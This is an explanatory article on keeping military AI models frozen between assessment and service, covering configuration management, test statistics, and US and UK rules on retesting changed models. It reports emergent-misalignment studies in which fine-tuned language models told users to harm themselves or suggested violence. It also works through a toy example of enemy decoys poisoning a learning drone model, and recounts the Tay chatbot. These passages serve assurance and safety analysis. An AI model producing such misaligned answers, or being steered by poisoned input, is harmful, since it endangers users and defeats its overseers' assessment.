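# Frozen-weight deployment of AI in military systems: keeping the assessed model and the model in service the same

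## What it means to freeze a military AI model

Freezing a military AI model means fixing its weights, the numbers set during training that determine how the model turns inputs into outputs, so that the system itself, its users and its supplier cannot change them while it is in service. Armed forces test, review and approve a system based on evidence about one particular model. If the weights later change, that evidence may no longer describe the model soldiers are using. Freezing keeps the assessed model and the model in service the same, but it also prevents the model from adapting to conditions in the field.

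### Two examples

Two invented systems show the range of the problem. One is a vehicle-recognition model on a small reconnaissance drone. It has 50 million weights, which is modest. The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) says computer-vision models may have hundreds of millions. At two bytes per weight, the model is a file of about 100 megabytes, small enough to run on a computer aboard the aircraft with no radio link. The model takes in camera frames and, for each suspected vehicle, outputs a position in the frame, a type (truck, tank, car) and a confidence score. The drone is unarmed, but an operator who reads its reports may pass a location to an armed unit.

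The other is a large language model trained by a commercial company. It runs on a classified network, where headquarters staff use it to summarise reports, search files and draft plans. It has many billions of weights and needs a rack of servers.

The nearest public parallel is GenAI.mil, the platform on which the US defence department (now also called the Department of War) offers commercial language models to its workforce. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access*, reported that the department was adding ChatGPT and Grok to the platform, which had offered Google's Gemini. ExecutiveGov's *War Department Adds OpenAI, Starshield AI Tools to GenAI.mil* reports that more than 1.7 million people had used the platform in its first nine months, and that the department intends its version of ChatGPT for document-heavy work in planning, policy,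 logistics and administration. This is the same kind of work as in the invented example, but the level of secrecy differs because both new tools are accredited for controlled unclassified information.

Both kinds of system can fall under the same rules. The British Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), a directive for defence projects that include AI, covers uses such as object recognition in reconnaissance and language models in human-resources applications. It excludes common office tools when the material they produce carries little risk. How strictly a force must treat its language model therefore depends a good deal on how staff use the text.

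### Weights, training and inference

A model is a function with a very long list of adjustable numbers:

y = f(x; w)

Here x is the input (a camera frame, a question), y is the output, and w stands for all the weights together. Both examples are neural networks: layers of simple units, each of which multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds them up and passes a result to the next layer. Nobody chooses the weights by hand. Developers typically start from random values, run examples through the network, measure how wrong the outputs are, and shift every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. One such shift is

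w ← w − η ∇L(w; d)

where d is a batch of examples, L is the loss (a number that grows as the outputs get worse), ∇L is the gradient, which gives for each weight how fast the loss rises as that weight increases, and η sets the size of the step. Training repeats this a great many times. For the drone model, the right answers are labels that people have attached to aerial photographs. For a language model they are mostly the next words of existing text.

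Inference is the use of the finished model. The computer takes in x and calculates y, reading the weights w without changing them. Flying the drone for a year does not alter w, and neither does asking the language model a million questions, unless somebody has built a mechanism to update the weights. A chat assistant seems to pick things up as a conversation goes on because the surrounding software feeds the earlier part of the conversation back in as part of x, and people often mistake this for a change in the weights.

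### How the weights of a fielded model can change

Assessment here means all the testing, safety analysis and legal review on which approval to use the system rests. Let w(0) be the weights that passed assessment and w(t) the weights in service at a later time t. A model is frozen if, for as long as the approved version is in use,

w(t) = w(0)

In-service learning, also called online learning, breaks this equation by design. The fielded system goes on training with the data it meets:

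w(t+1) = w(t) − η ∇L(w(t); d(t))

The step is the same as in training, but d(t) is now whatever data the model encounters that day, and the answer treated as correct has to come from an operator's correction or the model's own prediction.

A toy version of the drone model shows how one learning step can change which objects it reports. It has two weights and scores each object by its boxiness and heat: score = w₁ × boxiness + w₂ × heat. It reports a vehicle when the score exceeds 0.5, and the assessed weights are 0.6 and 0.4. A parked truck with a cold engine (boxiness 1, heat 0) scores 0.6, so the model reports it. In service, the drone passes over a shed with a stove inside (boxiness 1, heat 0.5). The shed scores 0.8, so the model reports it as a vehicle. The operator marks the report as a mistake, and the system takes one learning step towards a score of zero for the shed. With a loss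 of half the squared error and a step size of 0.2, the weights fall to 0.44 and 0.32. The model still reports the shed, which now scores 0.60, but it no longer reports the cold truck, which scores 0.44.

A real network has so many weights that a single step will rarely do such visible damage, but over many steps the damage can be severe. *Continual Learning* (Lesort, 2020), a doctoral thesis on networks that learn from a sequence of tasks, describes how new data can interfere with what a network has already learned and erase it when the data change during learning. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. If drones learn in service, two that left the factory identical will also have different models after a week over different terrain.

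Retraining happens away from the fielded system. Developers train a new version, w′, perhaps on images that the drones have brought home, and put it through re-assessment, the testing and review that a changed model must pass before it replaces the old one. Only then does it go into service:

w(t) = w(0) before the replacement date, and w(t) = w′ from that date on

Each version of the model stays frozen while it is in service. Re-assessment of a new version includes regression tests, which check that it still does what the old version did correctly. The Ministry of Defence requires tests of both existing and new behaviour after an update, and names catastrophic forgetting as one of the problems these tests should detect.

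Unauthorised alteration covers every other way in which the numbers can come to differ:

w(t) = w(0) + δ

where δ is a change that nobody responsible for the system has approved. An intruder or an insider may have chosen δ with care, to make the drone blind to one type of launcher, say. A supplier may have pushed an update without telling anyone. Or a faulty memory chip may have flipped a few bits. Aboard the drone, an approved replacement and a substituted file look much alike, since in either case one file of 100 megabytes has taken the place of another. The difference lies in whether someone assessed the new file, and that is a fact about records and procedures which no inspection of the aircraft's behaviour will reliably reveal.

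Some systems can also change their own instructions, stored memory, tools or code. Self-modification covers all these changes as well as in-service learning. A language model with frozen weights is still self-modifying if it can edit its stored memory.

### What stays free to vary

Freezing the weights fixes the function f but not its outputs, because the inputs keep changing. The Department of Defense warns testers that some models are brittle, meaning that a very small difference in input can sharply change the output. It says this can make a test unrepeatable in practice, because nobody can recreate the exact input. A frozen drone model may recognise a truck in one frame and miss it in the next. A frozen language model can also answer the same question differently on two occasions, because the software around it usually picks each word partly at random from the probabilities that the model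 computes.

A frozen model can also lose accuracy when its surroundings change. This may happen when an enemy repaints its vehicles, snow falls or a new type of truck appears, even though the model's weights have not changed. The growing mismatch between the conditions a model was trained for and those it meets is called drift. (Usage varies, and the Ministry of Defence lists "model drift" among the unwanted effects of updating a model.) A system's operational design domain is the set of stated conditions in which testers have shown that it performs acceptably. For the drone, these might be daylight, temperate farmland and heights between 300 and 1,500 metres. If the unit deploys to a desert, the assessment no longer covers the drone's use, although the model is identical. The British directive therefore requires monitoring of the operating environment as well as of the AI's performance.

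Freezing a model is temporary. The Department of Defense expects programmes to keep test teams, tools and facilities running after fielding, when an ordinary programme might have shrunk or closed them, partly because developers will change the model and the changed model will need retesting.

### From development to service

Nothing is frozen during development. Developers usually train several models in succession before one is good enough, and they may change the data, the type of model or the software around it as they do. The stages that follow have different names in different countries and overlap in practice, but the general sequence is fairly common.

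Developmental testing comes first and runs alongside the engineering, to find out what the system can do and where it fails. Testers usually begin with the model alone, then move on to simulations, prototype hardware and finally something close to the production system. The Ministry of Defence requires developers to keep separate data for training, for their own tests and for verification, with the verification data going to a separate team. When a late test exposes a fault in the model, developers may have to retrain it, and some of the earlier results then apply only to the old version.

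In operational testing, the intended users operate the system under conditions as realistic as the testers can arrange. In the United States, the Department of Defense's *DoD Instruction 5000.98* (2024) sets the general policy for this stage, and *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) gives procedures for AI-enabled and autonomous systems. A readiness review before the test covers the developmental test results, the remaining risks and the certifications. A safety evaluator must issue a Safety Release before service members take part, and a later Safety Confirmation supports the decision to field the system.

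In British practice, the safety evidence goes into a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. Risks specific to AI have to go into the safety case for the whole system, so the drone's safety case would have to cover the risk of the model missing vehicles as well as the risk of the aircraft falling.

Lawyers, meanwhile, review new weapons to determine whether international law would prohibit their use in some or all circumstances. Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires the states that have joined it to do this. It is less clear how far such a review applies to a sensor that only reports targets than to a missile. A senior official or board then weighs the evidence and approves the system, sometimes with conditions, and units receive it.

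The language model, by contrast, would not normally need a weapons review. The requirement its sponsors hear most about is security accreditation, which establishes that a system may handle information of a given sensitivity. Accreditation is not evidence that the model's summaries are accurate, so somebody has to test their accuracy separately, for the ways staff will use them.

### Configuration management

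All of these stages produce evidence about a particular build, and engineers learned from bad experience to record which one. According to the textbook *Engineering and Technology Management Tools and Applications*, staff on the American missile programme of the 1950s found that prototypes were in orbit with poor records of the changes made to them, especially of part numbers. In 1962 the US Air Force issued a manual, AFSCM 375-1, on what it called configuration management. *AFSCM 375-1 in Retrospect* (Bashaw and Gardella, 1967) defined the term for the Air Force's Electronic Systems Division as managing the technical requirements that define a system or piece of equipment, and changes to those requirements. In practice, this means identifying every part and version, controlling who may change it, and recording its current state from first design to disposal.

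Configuration management spread from hardware to software early. The U.S. Air Force's *Systems management* (1971) covered configuration management for computer programs as well as for systems, equipment and munitions. Model weights can be put under the same control, but they are harder to inspect. A mechanic can often see that a bracket is the wrong one, whereas two versions of the drone model are files of equal size, each holding 50 million numbers that a reader can't interpret, and only an exact comparison with a record will tell them apart. That record is the assessed configuration: the exact weights, software, settings and hardware that testers assessed, in a form that can be compared with what is in service.

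Configuration management treats retraining a model very differently from letting it learn aboard the fielded system. Retraining, however frequent, produces distinct versions, and a force can record, test and freeze each one if it has the staff and the time. This isn't possible when a model learns aboard the fielded system, because its weights may change again before anyone has finished testing them. The Department of Defense argues in its guidebook that plans for using machine learning systems call for continuous retraining and additional learning, so that "fixed test configurations are a thing of the past", and that evaluators must draw conclusions that hold beyond the versions they tested. This is probably right as a forecast of the workload, but it doesn't distinguish between the two kinds of change.

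## Why the model in service should be the model that was assessed

Test results for one set of weights apply to a changed set only if there is reason to think the two models behave alike. Engineers can often give such a reason for ordinary equipment, but they usually can't for neural networks, and the case for freezing the weights depends on this.

### Why evidence does not carry over by itself

With ordinary software, engineers can have good reason to keep relying on earlier test results after a change. *Engineering Reliable Deep Learning Systems* (Santhanam, Farchi and Pankratius, 2019) explains that programmers divide software into units with clear boundaries and decide at design time how each unit should behave. A bug is a departure from that expected behaviour. An engineer who alters the unit that converts map coordinates can read the altered lines, list the other units that depend on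 them and test those again, leaving most of the earlier test results valid.

A neural network has no such units. No specification links its inputs to its outputs, because the developers had only examples to work from. One weight in the drone model may help recognize trucks, tanks and sheds. Santhanam and colleagues sum up earlier research on machine learning components with the phrase "Change Anything - Changes Everything". Some of the experiments below show that this is an exaggeration, but it is a sensible starting assumption for anyone approving a change.

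Testers face a related problem even when the model stays the same. They can't try every input, so they test some and infer how the model will behave on the rest. The Department of Defense warns that machine learning lacks the predictive theory that would justify such inferences. It also lists the rapid pace of configuration changes among the things that make it harder for testers to generalise from particular tests. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Pentagon's digital and AI office and two research organisations, likewise observes that typically no formal theory guarantees a model's behaviour. Without one, nobody can compare two sets of weights and work out how the outputs will differ.

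Applying the old evidence to changed weights therefore requires more tests or a further argument. The change was usually meant to improve the model and may well have done so, but until someone checks, the force is relying on the developer's expectation that it did.

### What 300 clean trials establish

Suppose testers show the drone model 300 vehicles, chosen independently from the conditions in which the unit will fly, and the model finds them all. Let p be its true failure rate, the share of such vehicles that it would miss in the long run. The probability of 300 successes in a row is

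(1 − p)³⁰⁰

If p were 1%, this would come to about 4.9%. A model that misses one vehicle in a hundred would pass the test less than one time in twenty, so testers can state with 95% confidence that p is below about 1%. For n trials, the same reasoning gives

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3, and for small p, p ≈ 3/n

If a system completes a number of trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about three divided by that number, which statisticians call the rule of three. Testers need about 3,000 trials without a failure to bring the bound down to 0.1%. One failure in 300 trials raises the bound from 1% to about 1.6%.

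The calculation assumes that every trial tested the same model. If the drone learns after each trial, trial i tests version i, which has its own failure rate pᵢ. The probability of a clean run is then

(1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p₃₀₀) ≤ (1 − p̄)³⁰⁰

where p̄ is the average of the 300 failure rates. (The inequality holds because a geometric mean never exceeds an arithmetic mean.) A clean run still limits that average to about 1%, but the average covers versions that the drone has already overwritten. It sets no limit on the failure rate of version 301, which will fly tomorrow, unless someone can show how far one learning step can move the rate.

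A retrained model also starts with no clean trials. A force that wants a 0.1% bound and replaces its model every month would need about 36,000 new trials a year, unless it can show that each change is bounded.

### Narrow training with wide effects

The most striking evidence that a modest change to a model can affect more than intended comes from fine-tuning language models, which means training a finished model further on a smaller, specialised set of examples. A headquarters might commission fine-tuning to teach a commercial model its abbreviations and report formats.

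Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on code with security flaws, using 6,000 examples according to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026). The model then gave misaligned answers to questions unrelated to code, 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% of the time on 48 questions the researchers had fixed in advance. It told users to electrocute themselves and suggested violence as a way to make quick money (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026, *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*). This effect, called emergent misalignment, largely disappeared when Betley and colleagues presented the same flawed code as material for a security course, so a reviewer who read only the code would have had trouble telling the harmful dataset from the harmless one.

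Nadaf ran the same comparison on a smaller open model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, and did not find the same pattern. Before fine-tuning, the model gave no misaligned answers in 400 attempts at the eight questions. The rule of three would put its rate below 0.75% if the attempts were independent, but they weren't, since the same eight questions were repeated. This result was a poor guide to how either fine-tuned version would behave. The rate was between 1.8% and 5.2% after fine-tuning on the insecure code, and between 4.5% and 8.0% after fine-tuning on the supposedly harmless educational version.

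Other training data had larger effects. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B, a much bigger model, on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7% and lowered its score on a separate honesty test from 56.3% to 46.2%.

Domingues and colleagues looked at how far such results vary. They fine-tuned eight models on each of 13 datasets and tested them on up to 3,202 items, leaving out those that matched the subject of the fine-tuning. The items covered eight kinds of misbehaviour, among them deception, discrimination and dangerous content. For each kind, the researchers measured how much of the remaining room for deterioration the fine-tuning had used up:

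Δ = (r′ − r) / (1 − r)

Here r is the rate of misbehaviour before fine-tuning and r′ is the rate after it, so a score of 0 means no change and 1 means the worst possible result. The average score was 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B, 0.306 for Llama-3.3-70B and 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, with no clear relation to model size. Results from one model are therefore weak evidence about another. The near-zero score may even be due to the method, because the fine-tuning adjusted only part of that model's unusual architecture.

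These figures need some care because other language models judged the answers and the researchers trained each combination only once. Ministral also lost 6.7 percentage points on tests of general capability, so part of its score may reflect incompetence rather than a new disposition to cause harm. That distinction matters more to researchers than to someone deciding whether an approval still holds, since in either case the model no longer performs as it did in the assessment.

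In the same experiments, Domingues and colleagues also trained a control for 12 of the 13 datasets, using the same prompts with proper answers, and misbehaviour hardly rose. But they cite earlier work by Qi and colleagues (2023) and others, who found that fine-tuning on even a small amount of benign data can make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests.

A short re-test can also miss the damage. After fine-tuning on insecure code, the eight models scored an average of 0.00 on the usual eight-question test, but their average on the discrimination measure had worsened by 0.18. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical scores on that test, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one kind of misbehaviour.

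Researchers dispute how robust emergent misalignment is. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct alternately on risky and safe financial advice. At first, 40 safe examples seemed to reverse the misalignment and protect the model against a second round of risky training. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and once the researchers matched the lengths, they could misalign the model again. They conclude that the evidence for emergent misalignment is less robust than its discoverers claimed. They may be right, but their result makes an assessor's job harder, because if the length of the training answers can decide the outcome, a description of a planned change may leave out the detail that matters most.

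### Image models and simple classifiers

Most models on drones and weapons are small perception models, such as vehicle detectors, which are not expected to start recommending crimes. For such models the longer-established problem is catastrophic forgetting, in which training on new examples makes a network worse at what it learned before. Standard training assumes that the examples come from one unchanging distribution. Lesort instead trained networks on one set of image classes after another, then had them sort images from any of the sets. The images, which included handwritten digits and small colour photographs, are easy for a network that trains on all the classes together, but can be hard when the classes arrive in turn. A drone that learns in service would get its examples in much the same way, with a week of snow followed by a month of mud.

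One way to protect earlier learning is to identify the weights that mattered for it and hold them nearly still. Lesort offers a proof that such methods can't teach a network to distinguish between things it learned about at different times. A network might learn trucks one month and tractors the next without learning to tell them apart. Limiting how far important weights move is therefore not enough to show that the model still works.

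Even successful retraining can lose a lot of correct answers. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, built classifiers to predict reoffending, death in hospital and failure to repay a loan. They trained an old version on 200 examples and a new one on 5,000, then computed

C = (cases that both versions get right) / (cases that the old version gets right)

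The new version was better on average in all six combinations of task and method, but it got between 24% and 60% of the old version's correct cases wrong. The worst result came from a logistic regression, which is far simpler than a neural network. A model built from 200 examples is probably less stable than a mature vehicle detector, so these numbers likely overstate the usual loss. But they show that a model can improve on average and still make many new errors.

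### What operators learn about a version

New errors do extra harm when people have learned to work around the old ones. The drone's operators may have found that it confuses heated sheds with trucks but is nearly always right on open roads, so they check its reports near farmhouses and accept the rest. An update that corrects the shed errors but introduces mistakes on roads could improve the drone's average accuracy and still make it dangerous for operators to keep accepting road reports unchecked.

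Bansal and colleagues tested this with a game. Online workers judged whether box-like objects were defective, with advice from an AI assistant called Marvin that was right 80% of the time. A worker could accept the advice, gaining 4 cents if it was right and losing 16 cents if it was wrong, or use a perfect method that paid nothing. Accepting everything earned nothing on average (0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 16 = 0), so a worker could make money only by learning where Marvin failed, for example on blue squares. After 75 of the 150 rounds, the researchers raised Marvin's accuracy to 85%. Workers did better when the update added no new kinds of error. When it did add them, workers had to relearn when to trust Marvin, so they did worse than workers whose Marvin had stayed at 80%.

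The experiment was deliberately artificial, and the workers could not use their own expertise, whereas intelligence analysts would have other clues that a report was wrong. Still, a force that issues a new version on a known date can at least warn and retrain its operators. When a model changes a little on every flight, there is no such date, and operators may need different habits for two drones in the same unit.

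### An enemy who supplies the lessons

A model that keeps learning in service can learn from inputs an enemy supplies. In 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that learned from its conversations with Twitter users. The company shut it down a day later because of its obscene and inflammatory tweets, as Santhanam and colleagues recount. Kapusta and colleagues list data poisoning, which means planting harmful examples in a model's training data, among the threats to military AI. If a model learns in service, an enemy can attempt this without breaking into any computer.

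The two-weight model from the previous section shows how an enemy can use decoys to make a model that learns in service miss real targets. The model scores objects by boxiness and heat, with assessed weights of 0.6 and 0.4, and reports anything above 0.5. The enemy sets out two mock trucks with heaters inside (boxiness 1, heat 1). The first scores 1.0, so the model reports it. The operator correctly identifies it as a decoy and marks the report as a mistake, and one learning step lowers the weights to 0.4 and 0.2. The second mock truck scores 0.6, so the model reports it too, and another correction lowers the weights to 0.28 and 0.08. A real truck with its engine running now scores 0.36, and the model no longer reports it.

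The operator has done nothing wrong. A real network would need many more decoys, and designers could add safeguards, but the enemy has the advantage of choosing the examples. A frozen model would have reported both decoys and the real truck. But an enemy who discovers a disguise that fools a frozen model can keep using it until the force replaces the model.

### Investigation and responsibility

After a mistaken drone strike, investigators need to find out what the model did and why. If the weights were frozen, the drone recorded its inputs, and investigators have the same software and settings, they can rerun the model on the recorded frames and see whether the error recurs. They can then alter the frames to find what caused the error.

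If a drone's model keeps learning in service, investigators of a mistake must first recover the weights as they were when the drone made it. Each version of the model depends on all the earlier examples and their order, so the drone would have to save every example or regular copies of the model. Saving a 100-megabyte model once a second would take 360 gigabytes for an hour's flight. Storing that much is possible, though awkward on a small aircraft. Without these records, investigators may be unable to establish which version made the mistake.

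A lawyer reviewing a weapon has to judge how it will behave, and an official who accepts the remaining risk accepts it for a particular system. If the weights then change, they have approved a model that is no longer in use. Responsibility also becomes harder to assign. The developer wrote the learning rule, the operator supplied corrections and the enemy may have supplied decoys, but none of them chose the resulting weights. If a frozen model fails, there is at least a record of who approved that version.

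### Two objections

Matching weights show that the assessment covered the model in service, but they don't make the system safe or fix a weak assessment. A frozen model keeps every fault it had on the day of approval, and every drone in the fleet shares those faults. If the drones pass 10,000 vehicles a day, they could miss 100 of them and remain within a 1% failure rate. Conditions in the field may also drift from those tested. Kapusta and colleagues call for periodic or event-driven revalidation because performance can change with the scenario as well as with the AI.

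A harder objection is that exact identity may be stricter than necessary. A change in the last digit of one weight will rarely matter, and the controls in the fine-tuning experiments mostly caused little misbehaviour. There is also a simple way to carry old evidence over to a new version. Let ε be the share of vehicles, in the conditions of use, for which the two versions give different outputs. The new version can fail only where the old one failed or where the two differ, so its failure rate p′ satisfies

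p′ ≤ p + ε

If engineers run both versions on recorded images of 3,000 representative vehicles and find no differences, the rule of three puts ε below about 0.1%. Together with the original 1% bound, this puts p′ below about 1.1%. The combined confidence is at least 90% rather than 95%, because either bound could be wrong. The Department of Defense similarly holds that whether a revised model needs validation again may depend on the nature of the change.

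Assessors may also become able to predict where a change will do harm. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, measured how close each of 822 prompts lay to the planned fine-tuning data in the original model's internal representation. Closer prompts tended to produce worse answers after fine-tuning, with an average rank correlation between distance and harm of −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset. Changing the format of the training data but not its content cut the misalignment rate by about half. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, also found that a model's internal activity before fine-tuning could predict its alignment scores afterwards. An assessor could use such methods to decide what to test first, but they can't replace the tests, because a correlation between averages sets no upper limit on the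 failure rate.

The objection therefore shows that engineers need not repeat the whole assessment after every change. It gives less support to letting a model learn in service, because engineers can compare two versions only if the new one stays fixed during the comparison.

A force could try to assess the learning procedure instead of any single model. It might run 300 separate periods of simulated service, let a model learn in each and test the result. If every resulting model were acceptable, the rule of three would put the procedure's rate of producing unacceptable models below about 1%. This would be evidence about untested versions, which the Pentagon asks evaluators to provide in its guidance. But the bound would hold only if the data in the field resembled the data in those 300 runs, and an enemy could deliberately make the field data different.

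## What military rules say about learning and change in service

None of the main military rules on AI forbids a fielded system from learning. Most require the force to retest a system after it changes, but leave officials much freedom to decide which changes count and how much testing is enough. British military aviation rules come closest to calling for frozen weights, but only in a recommendation.

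The American rules are mainly in two U.S. Department of Defense documents. *Autonomy in weapon systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, sets policy for weapons that find or attack targets with some independence. *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), or DoD Manual 5000.101, gives procedures for testing AI-enabled systems. In Britain, the Ministry of Defence's directive on dependable AI, JSP 936, applies across defence, and the Military Aviation Authority's *Use of Artificial Intelligence within Systems and Equipment* (2025) adds guidance for aircraft. Two international texts also matter: Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, on the legal review of new weapons, and the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023.

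| Text | Force | Learning in service | What triggers re-assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09, U.S. Department of Defense | Binding within the department | Silent | Any change after initial operational testing; some substantial changes also need new senior approval |
| Manual 5000.101, U.S. Department of Defense | Binding within the department | Allowed if test plans cover it; no procedures for reinforcement learning or generative AI | Criteria that each programme sets for itself |
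| JSP 936, Ministry of Defence | Binding, with some parts only recommended | Conditional on control and assurance | Any update to the AI, or a substantive change to the system that hosts it |
| Notice RN/2025/04, Military Aviation Authority | Guidance | Discouraged for safety-related functions | Existing certification rules |
| Political Declaration | Not legally binding | Conditional on checks such as monitoring | No specific trigger |
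| Article 36 | Binding on states that have joined the Protocol | Silent | A new weapon, means or method of warfare |

### Which systems the rules cover

Directive 3000.09 exempts unarmed platforms, so it doesn't cover the reconnaissance drone described earlier. It doesn't cover the headquarters language model either, because the model isn't a weapon system. The directive would apply to the drone if an army fitted it with weapons. The directive classes a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected.

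Some analysts think this leaves out too much. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), argues for treating the software that combines sensor feeds, selects targets and decides when to strike as a weapon system in its own right. That might cover the unarmed drone's model, since an operator can pass its reports to an armed unit.

Manual 5000.101 also covers unarmed systems. It concentrates on supervised learning, in which a model is trained on examples with known answers, as the drone's was. It excludes generative AI, so neither American document gives a procedure for a headquarters whose language model changes. It also excludes reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward. A drone that learns in service from an operator's corrections is doing supervised learning, but one that tries different search patterns and keeps those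 that find the most vehicles is doing reinforcement learning. The U.S. Department of Defense intends to extend the manual to the excluded kinds of AI once test methods for them mature, so later versions may drop these exclusions.

### Testing again after a change

Directive 3000.09 requires programmes to test "any further changes to the system" after initial operational testing, to make sure they haven't degraded critical safety features. The text doesn't mention machine learning or distinguish between causes of change, so on a natural reading it covers a retrained model, a rewritten line of code and a learning step aboard an aircraft.

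The duty allows some flexibility. The testing has to be "appropriate", and the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, the department's senior official for such tests, directs it. The directive calls for automated tools, including simulation, whenever feasible. If the Director agreed, a programme could therefore meet the requirement for a small update by running automated tests and reviewing the results.

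How much testing a learned change needs depends partly on whether it affects the system's operating states or its state transition matrix. The directive defines an operating state as "a variable or vector reflecting the status of the system". The state transition matrix describes the system's ability to move from one state to another. A new or revised state needs additional tests of its own, and a change to the matrix may require a new operational test of the whole system.

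On an everyday reading, an armed drone's states might be searching, tracking, attacking and returning. Retraining the model doesn't change these states or the permitted moves between them, although the drone may now attack a tractor it used to ignore. But the weights are also a vector that reflects the system's status, so on a literal reading every learning step creates a new state. The directive doesn't specify which reading applies. A dangerous change could pass with light testing under the everyday reading, while in-service learning would be almost impossible to test under the literal one. A programme that wants its drones to learn would first need the Director to decide which reading applies.

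The U.S. Department of Defense also requires that its weapons be easy to change. Tests must confirm that engineers can rapidly reprogram an AI system's autonomy algorithms on new input data. Before fielding a weapon that needs senior approval, officials must verify that engineers can do this quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour, and that someone is monitoring for changes in the environment, the data and the way units use the system. A frozen model can satisfy these requirements only if the force has a working way to replace it.

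### When a change needs new senior approval

Some autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The Under Secretary of Defense for Policy and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve both times. The under secretary responsible for research joins them before development, and the one responsible for acquisition joins them before fielding.

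A modified weapon has to go through both reviews again if any of the following "substantially differ" from what the officials approved, so that the weapon falls outside the scope of the approval:

- the system's algorithms
- its intended missions
- its intended operational environments
- its intended targets
- the countermeasures expected from an enemy

Suppose the officials approved an armed drone that attacks tanks over temperate farmland. Retraining it to attack supply trucks changes the intended targets, and retraining it for use in the Arctic changes the intended environment. Either change may well require a new review. The directive gives no numerical threshold for a substantial difference, so someone has to compare the change with the scope of the original approval. That comparison is much easier if the approval names the targets, terrain, season and acceptable error rates than if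 it names only the drone.

In-service learning is harder to fit into this list because four of the five items concern what people intend or expect. If the drone gradually learns to treat tractors as tanks, its intended targets are still tanks. Only the item on algorithms can cover a change that nobody intended, and the directive doesn't define "algorithm". Manual 5000.101 defines it, for its own purposes, as a mathematical process that creates a model when run on data. If officials applied that definition to the directive, new weights would change the drone's model but not its algorithm, so learning alone would never trigger a new review. Officials could also read "system algorithms" to include the weights, since the weights determine which objects the drone attacks. The second reading fits the purpose of the review better, but the text doesn't require it.

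Many weapons never need senior review. The exemptions cover semi-autonomous weapons, as well as operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, crewed platforms or uncrewed vehicles against materiel (equipment) targets. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can also waive the review for urgent military need, but not the separate duty to test changes. A Pentagon spokesperson said in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to undergo the review, Breaking Defense reported after the 2023 revision. When campaigners asked again in 2023, the Pentagon declined to comment on specific weapons. So there is no public record of officials deciding whether a learned change was substantial.

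Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official who presented the 2023 text, told reporters that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", which includes weapons that learn.

### Changes to the American rules in 2026

The directive may soon change. As of March 2026, it had last been updated in January 2023, according to a primer from the Congressional Research Service (2026). On 5 June President Trump signed a memorandum, NSPM-11, that according to CSIS ordered an update within 90 days and yearly reviews after that. AP's *Trump Calls for Military to Accelerate Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that the new version was to take account of AI's rapidly evolving capabilities. The update was still pending in late July, when Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* argued that it should tighten the definitions. The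 90 days ran out on 3 September, and there had been no public sign of a new version by late November, so the 2023 text appears to remain in force.

The Pentagon has moved to reduce repeat reviews of counter-drone systems. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes a memorandum that Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, signed on 28 September 2026. In it, he tells officials to use approvals and test results from other parts of the department, and to issue interim approvals when testing points to low or manageable risk. In an announcement reprinted by the St Kitts Nevis Observer as *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, the Pentagon tells the services not to review a system's safety a second time if its configuration and use are unchanged, unless "a material change creates a new risk". Vincent (2026),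 in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, reported in November that Hegseth had reissued the guidance, so the exact wording may have changed.

This policy favours frozen weights because a unit can use another service's review of a counter-drone system if it shows that its own system has the same configuration. If two systems have been learning in different places, their configurations differ, and someone must decide whether the difference is material before either unit can rely on the other's review. The policy also gives officials who want a quick decision a reason to call a change immaterial.

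### What test plans must say about training

Manual 5000.101 comes much closer than the directive to addressing in-service learning. Test plans must state when, how and how often developers train the models, and whether they train them during test events. Plans must also identify the testing, regression and validation that follow training, and relate changes in performance to earlier tests. This last requirement addresses the problem of 300 clean trials spread over 300 versions of a model, because a plan that met it would have to show which results belong to which version.

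The manual also requires testers to characterise unexpected behaviour as a system "learns and changes its behavior based on the input data it operates within". This implies that the U.S. Department of Defense has not ruled out learning during use. Programme managers need a strategy to keep field data from harming the model's behaviour. Testers must support automatic alerts, ways to disengage a system and the ability to return to an earlier version.

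Each programme manager has to write down the criteria that will trigger new operational testing after fielding, and the manual doesn't supply them. For the drone, a manager could choose any replacement of the weights, a move to new terrain or a fall in measured accuracy. Another manager with a similar aircraft could choose only a fall in accuracy, and a supplier's update would then trigger no new operational test under the plan. The quality of the protection therefore depends on the plan, which few people outside the programme will read. A reviewer who wants to know whether a deployment is sound should ask for it early.

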